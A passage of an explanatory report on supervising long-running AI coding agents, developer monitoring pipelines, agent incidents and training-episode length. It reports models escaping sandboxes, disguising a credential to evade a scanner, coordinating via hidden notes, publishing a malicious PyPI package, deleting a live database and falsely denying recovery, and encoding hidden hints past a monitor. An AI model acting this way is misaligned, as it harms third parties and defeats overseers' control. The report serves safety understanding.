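Developers also recommend closer supervision in some cases. Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code but still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) tells users who give Codex internet access to limit that access to trusted sites and review the output carefully. Cursor's long-running agents wait for the user to approve a plan, and the user then reviews the finished pull request.

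These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different moments in a run.

| When a person steps in | Example | What this can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Cursor's plan approval | A wrong approach | Anything the plan doesn't mention |
| During the run | Anthropic's advice on production systems | A harmful action before it happens | Whatever happens while nobody is looking |
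| When called | A question from the agent, or an alert from a monitor | Problems that the agent or monitor recognises | Problems that neither recognises |
| After the run | Review of a pull request | Faults in the code | Harm already done elsewhere |

Developers and their customers hold people responsible for the result. At an OpenAI event in December 2025, speakers discussed working faster with agents while keeping humans "fully accountable for every line that ships". Chad Kunsman of Gusto told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens".

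People probably can't exercise that responsibility by reading the code. OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, which has the motto "Humans steer. Agents execute.", describes a product of about a million lines, all written by Codex. An engineer who reviewed 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours to read it once, about a year of full-time work. People accountable for that much code have to rely on tests and other agents. At the December event, an engineer named Friel had Codex create a "watchdog" agent to keep a long rewrite in line with its requirements.

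### How users checked in

The customers these companies describe mostly checked on their agents at intervals. Asana kept its machine awake, let the agents work day and night, and reviewed their progress every morning and evening. Kai Zhou of Nuro runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but he didn't review the results of his overnight run until morning. According to OpenAI, engineers at Notion give Codex a set of tasks and a way to check its work, then step away.

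Asana also encourages other companies to have an agent work on a problem over a weekend and check the result on Monday. That would lengthen the gap between checks from about 12 hours to about 60. These are success stories that OpenAI, Anthropic and their customers chose to publish, so they show that such gaps can work but not how often the runs go wrong.

Users can also check on an agent sooner. In Codex, they can ask for a goal's status or pause it. Anthropic explains that a researcher running Claude Code on a computing cluster can reconnect to the agent's terminal to check on it or steer it. In August 2026, Anthropic added an option for one Claude Code session to be notified when another next goes idle. This helps when an agent has finished or got stuck, but it doesn't alert anyone while an agent is still working, even if it is deleting the wrong files.

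Moore, who reported the idle notices in the *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026), argues that an agent working toward a goal for days needs supervision, a spending limit and an audit trail. In his view, Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI "shipped the long-running part first".

OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across edits the user had made during the run. It therefore trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. With older models, pausing the run before making a correction may be safer than editing files the agent is working on.

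### What developers monitor themselves

Developers also monitor for dangerous behaviour themselves. By default, Anthropic requires customers using Claude's Fable models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is preparing an alternative for large companies, in which automated monitoring would run on prompts and responses stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without Anthropic retaining their data.

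OpenAI has described its internal monitoring in more detail, partly because that monitoring failed. On 21 July 2026, it disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months before the break-in, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know existed. OpenAI said it had been monitoring only its "highest risk workloads". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring".

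In response, the company first paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the monitoring it introduced that summer:

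1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated reviewers, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a problem.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

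The last rule is sensible for long runs because uncertainty leads to a pause. Under the opposite rule, an agent could keep running all night while people debated what it was doing.

This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If an agent's computing costs $20 an hour, monitoring adds about $4. A software engineer on $300,000 a year costs about $150 an hour, so automated monitoring is far cheaper than having a person watch the screen.

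In November, OpenAI introduced a faster way to stop a run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that covers all research jobs in which a model produces output. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of somebody deciding to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself goes down. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training is now done offline and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

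The 35 seconds cover only the last step. If an alert takes the full 30 minutes and the teams then take their full 30 minutes, about an hour can pass between the system surfacing a problem and the agent stopping.

Late-2026 rules also cover decisions before a run starts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses involving tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, although OpenAI says it is still building towards a full safety case. Outside researchers have found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*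 names four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that now assess its safeguards from inside the company.

### Incidents that took seconds

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building, although he had told it to make no more changes. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

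Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described a similar loss on 25 April 2026. He said an agent in Cursor running Claude Opus had destroyed three months of customer data in nine seconds. Crane held Cursor and Claude partly responsible, but Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that many people online blamed Crane. In September, a Claude Code user reported losing 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*.

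Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes another reported loss, involving an agent with access to a production server. Most of these accounts come from the people who lost the data, so the details may be incomplete.

Run length hardly mattered here. An agent can delete a live database in nine seconds, so even a user watching the screen would probably have been too slow to stop it. A longer run gives the agent more opportunities to issue such a command, but the immediate problem is its access to live data. Replit's remedy addressed that access and would work equally well for runs of any length.

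### Incidents that took hours

OpenAI confirmed a different kind of failure in July 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub.

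OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The pull request only revealed a faster way to train a small language model, which harmed nobody. If it had contained confidential code or personal data, closing it would have been too late.

In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time wasn't enough, because a series of steps that each looked acceptable could produce a result nobody would have approved. It paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and trained this model to retain them better.

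When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI rated the missed actions as low severity. One of them was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out, so the low rating was partly due to luck.

#### Claude on the real internet

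The most detailed record of how a long run goes wrong comes from Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude was asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

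| Incident | Cause | Time to discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Conflicting instructions, weak sandbox | Not published | Paused access, added whole-run monitoring |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Test environment wrongly connected to the internet | Up to about three months | Stopped all cyber tests, then tightened isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | The same kind of misconfiguration | About seven months | Wider search, outside investigation by METR |

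The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some transcripts. It could find these cases so late because it still had the records. If something similar happened in a customer's run, a record kept for 30 days would be gone long before a search seven months later.

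In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within about an hour.

According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model reached the real internet at about action 30 and settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69. It then spent hundreds of actions trying to register an email address, find a phone number and get money to pay for one. It published the package around action 1,400 of 1,881.

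Anthropic says the runs in these incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, between 7 and 24 hours passed from the plan to the publication. Someone who checked every 12 hours, as Asana did, would have had at least a 59% chance of checking during that time, and an agent trying to get money to buy a phone number should have looked odd. The same person would have a one in 4,800 chance of checking during a deletion that takes nine seconds.

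The long run gave the model the hours it needed to carry out its plan. It also gave people time to stop the model, but nobody was watching.

But a brief reminder might not have been enough to stop it. Anthropic replayed parts of the run and inserted a message telling the model to stay within the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when the message came three steps earlier. If a user types a correction and leaves the run unattended, the model may no longer follow it after a few more steps, whereas a pause or a fixed block doesn't depend on the model's attention.

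In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. By September, it had concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. That reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors into treating the target as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in later tests, and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

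An agent can also take unauthorised actions online when its internet access is intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 did this after the testers had deliberately given it access.

### Reviewing results or watching steps

The main argument for reviewing results is that it saves people time. Reading each of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 run for ten seconds would take more than five hours, and most people's attention would fade well before the end. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands after seeing 50 prompts. Asana's engineer could instead review finished changes twice a day, because each agent worked in a separate copy of the code and nothing reached the product without approval.

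Reviewing results does not help once an action has taken effect outside that copy. A later review could not have saved Crane's customer data, or kept the method off GitHub or the package off PyPI. Even OpenAI's internal procedure, which may take an hour to stop an agent, is too slow to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

The two positions are compatible if users separate the actions they can undo from those they can't. An agent can edit code on its own branch for days, and a person can review the result. Deleting live data, publishing, or contacting other people should be blocked or need approval first. Some of Anthropic's customers already work this way. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, for example, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

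Deciding which work can be reviewed later depends on knowing what the agent can reach. OpenAI's model found a way out of its sandbox, and Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet when everyone involved thought they weren't. In both cases, people treated the work as safe to review later because they believed nothing could leave the test environment. Anthropic now lists checking every route to the internet before a test begins among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. This check takes no more work for a long run than for a short one.

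## What a longer run does to the idea of an episode

Reviews, monitors and blocked actions limit what an agent can do during a run. Some safety researchers also want to limit what a model learns to plan for by keeping its training episodes short. Running an agent for days doesn't necessarily defeat that protection, because the episodes it was trained on may still be short.

### How an episode adds up reward

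In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes the choices that led to high reward more likely. An episode is the stretch from one reset to the next over which training adds up the reward. The total still to come, counted from any action in the episode, is the return:

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … + γⁿ*r*ₙ

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the current action and *r*ₙ is the reward for the last one. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 the last reward counts in full.

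Suppose an agent takes one action every 30 seconds. The last two columns show how much the reward for its last action counts towards the return from its first.

| Length of episode | Actions | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 99% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 2,880 | 6% | 100% |
| 1 week | 20,160 | Practically 0% | 100% |

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, a reward loses half its weight after about 690 actions, or a little under six hours. But developers don't have to discount rewards. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) set γ to 1 in *CompactionRL* when they trained coding agents to work across compactions.

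### Why a short episode might be safer

Suppose training rewards a coding agent for the state of its code after ten minutes. If the agent spends one of those minutes creating a secret account to use next week, the account adds nothing to its reward, and the lost minute may reduce it. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to learn to make such plans.

A model trained on ten-minute episodes may still care about what happens after them. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether models might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He imagines training a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes. A model that wants coins within ten minutes and one that wants as many as possible over all time could earn the same reward, so the reward alone wouldn't favour either. The model with the long-term goal would earn less reward only if it gave up coins during the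 ten minutes to get more later.

Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is whatever developers treat as one task, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The "incentivized episode" is the time after an action during which its consequences can directly affect how training changes the model. If training lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, but it may be much shorter.

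The span a developer calls an episode can differ from the span that training rewards. In one test, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, the agent should take the point. Carlsmith reports that Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that simple agents trained with a standard method took it. But some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later episodes. A developer therefore can't establish the rewarded span just by deciding what to call an episode.

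Carlsmith adds that a model may measure time in steps or tokens instead of hours. An agent that has learned to finish within 100 actions could still wait three days between two of them.

### Training one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to keep the rewarded span short without making the model useless for longer tasks. The method rewards each action for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The estimate must not depend on what actually happens next. So the agent can learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

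In one experiment, a language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and to use the hint in its decision. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the rewrites. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

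In a second experiment, a model wrote tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on higher-quality hidden tests.

MONA can't prevent harm within a single step, so each step must be too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage. If a developer treated a nine-hour session as one step, MONA would give no protection inside it. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones, whereas discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. In a simple grid world, a longer horizon made cheating more likely but also tended to improve performance.

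Carlsmith is less comfortable with rewarding predicted usefulness. He thinks it could itself produce long-term goals, because an overseer who only predicts the consequences may not notice which long-term goal the model is learning. He still considers a model that cares only about short-term approval of its plans quite a bit safer than one that directly pursues a long-term goal.

### How long are the training tasks?

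A deployed run doesn't normally change the model. A developer could train a model on ten-minute tasks, and a customer could then run it for a week in goal mode without the outcome entering its training. The length of a product's runs is therefore weak evidence about the length of the model's training episodes.

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said it had trained the model to work across context windows, but not how long the training tasks were. The 24-hour runs in the announcement were evaluations, not training. In July 2026, OpenAI described a later internal model as "trained for long-running tasks", which could mean tasks of an hour or of several days.

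Cursor has disclosed more in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which explains that the final reward applies to every token the model produced in a training attempt, even if the attempt included several summaries. The report mentions tasks with hundreds of tool calls but doesn't give their duration. At 30 seconds each, 300 calls would take two and a half hours. Cursor also subtracts a penalty for tokens, tool calls and turns, which discourages needless length.

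Academic experiments give exact limits. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) allowed up to 200 steps on software tasks, which would take 100 minutes at 30 seconds per step. Li and colleagues allowed three compactions per attempt, with context limits of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens. The developers of the open model GLM-5.2 used Li and colleagues' method in training, possibly with different limits.

Longer tasks also slow down training. Jiang and colleagues updated their model 150 times, which would take about five months if each update had to wait for a new set of day-long attempts. Cursor reduces such delays by updating its model while attempts are still under way.

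In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the MONA paper, suggested that developers might use reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most", not over a year. He accepted that training might accidentally make models deceptive, but said the limited length was a reason to doubt the more ambitious arguments about scheming. A month is long enough for nearly every run in the developers' announcements, and allows 86,400 actions at one every 30 seconds. The published experiments and the cost of long attempts suggest that most training tasks are far shorter than that, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's longest training tasks could be much longer than the published ones.

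### Three places where a run seems to end

| | Compaction in one session | Resets joined by files | Subagents under one goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is carried over | A summary, sometimes recent messages, and the files | The files and any handoff note | Reports to the main agent, and shared files |
| Who can stop it | The user, or the harness at a budget limit | The user, or the harness between sessions | The user, but stopping one subagent may leave the rest running |
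| When a human next looks | Usually when the turn ends | When the harness finishes or somebody checks | Usually when the main agent reports |
| Where the rewarded span ends | At the end of the task, in published methods | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

#### Compaction

Compaction clears most of the context window, but in the published training methods the episode continues. Treating each stretch between compactions separately would have put the final reward at the end of every stretch, making early actions look much closer to the outcome than they were. To avoid this, Li and colleagues reduced the credit for each action according to how many tokens the model produced in later stretches.

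Jiang and colleagues went further by comparing how the model would act after a compaction with how it would act with the full history, and training it to make the two more alike. This raised scores by 4.6 percentage points on a search test and 4.3 on a coding test, compared with training on task success alone. If the method worked perfectly, compaction would not affect the agent's behaviour and so would not be a boundary.

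A model that writes a summary for its own later use is also in much the same position as the model in the loan experiment. Both write text that shapes their later decisions and are rewarded for the result. If a developer penalised certain content in summaries but kept rewarding the final outcome, the model might learn to pass on that content in a disguised form. The similarity makes this worth testing, but it isn't evidence that this happens in any product.

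#### Resets

Files remain after a reset, although it looks more like a real boundary because the new session starts without the old conversation. A useful handoff note resembles the 10 points for the next day's agent, since it takes effort now and helps only later. Training that rewarded each session separately would give the model no incentive to write a good note. A developer could fix this by rewarding the earlier session for the later one's success, which would extend the rewarded span across the reset. Under MONA, an overseer would instead judge whether the note looked useful, without waiting for the next session.

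OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed which approach, if either, they use. A model can also write good notes because a prompt asks for them, so one can't infer from good notes how the developer trained it.

The log may preserve more than the files do. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, the harness can fetch events from before a compaction, so the earlier history may still be available after the context window is cleared.

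#### Subagents

A subagent may work for five minutes in its own context window, which looks like a short episode, but it reports to another agent and the larger task continues. In Anthropic's design, one agent can also pass a sandbox to another, so files can carry over even if they aren't in the report.

A subagent's reward would cover a short span of work if it depended only on the subagent's own report, but it would cover the whole project if every subagent shared a reward for the final product. Cassano and Rush named multi-agent coordination as a later goal for training Composer, which suggests that Cursor wasn't yet training it that way in March 2026.

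### Can checkpoints restore the boundary?

Short runs protected users because the agent soon stopped and a person could look at what it had done. Longer runs weaken that protection, however the developer trained the model. It is too strong to say that they also undo the protection of training on short episodes, because a customer's run doesn't change how the model was trained.

Demand for longer runs may also lead developers to lengthen training episodes. Cursor trains its model in a close copy of its product and says it is working on methods for longer problems, including better use of "longer term training signal". Carlsmith thinks that training on month-long episodes would make a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the month, because it would get more practice reasoning about distant consequences. He calls part of this argument speculative.

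Developers can restore much of the lost protection in a deployed run by adding checkpoints, resets and approval of plans. If an agent takes one action every 30 seconds, pausing for review every two hours limits it to 240 actions between reviews, compared with 1,440 with a pause every 12 hours. This works only if the agent waits for the reviewer and the reviewer can see what will carry over. A readable handoff note is easier to check than OpenAI's encrypted compaction item.

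However, a pause in the product doesn't shorten the rewarded span in training. When OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user, that user made edits during the training attempt, which then continued. To create a boundary in training, a developer would have to prevent rewards earned after a checkpoint from being credited to actions taken before it.

Approval of a plan is closest to MONA, because the user judges the plan before seeing its results. If a developer trained a model only on these judgments, the model could learn to plan far ahead without receiving reward for the outcome. If the developer instead used the user's decision to merge the finished code, the reward would depend on the result of the whole run. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a separate, fixed model's decisions, and the hidden hints about nationality returned.

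Competition also discourages developers from keeping boundaries that reduce performance. Anthropic dropped its context resets once a newer model no longer needed them, but a reset kept for safety would have to stay even if the agent worked better without it. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance, and in early 2025 they advised developers to improve monitoring before using MONA on the systems of the time.
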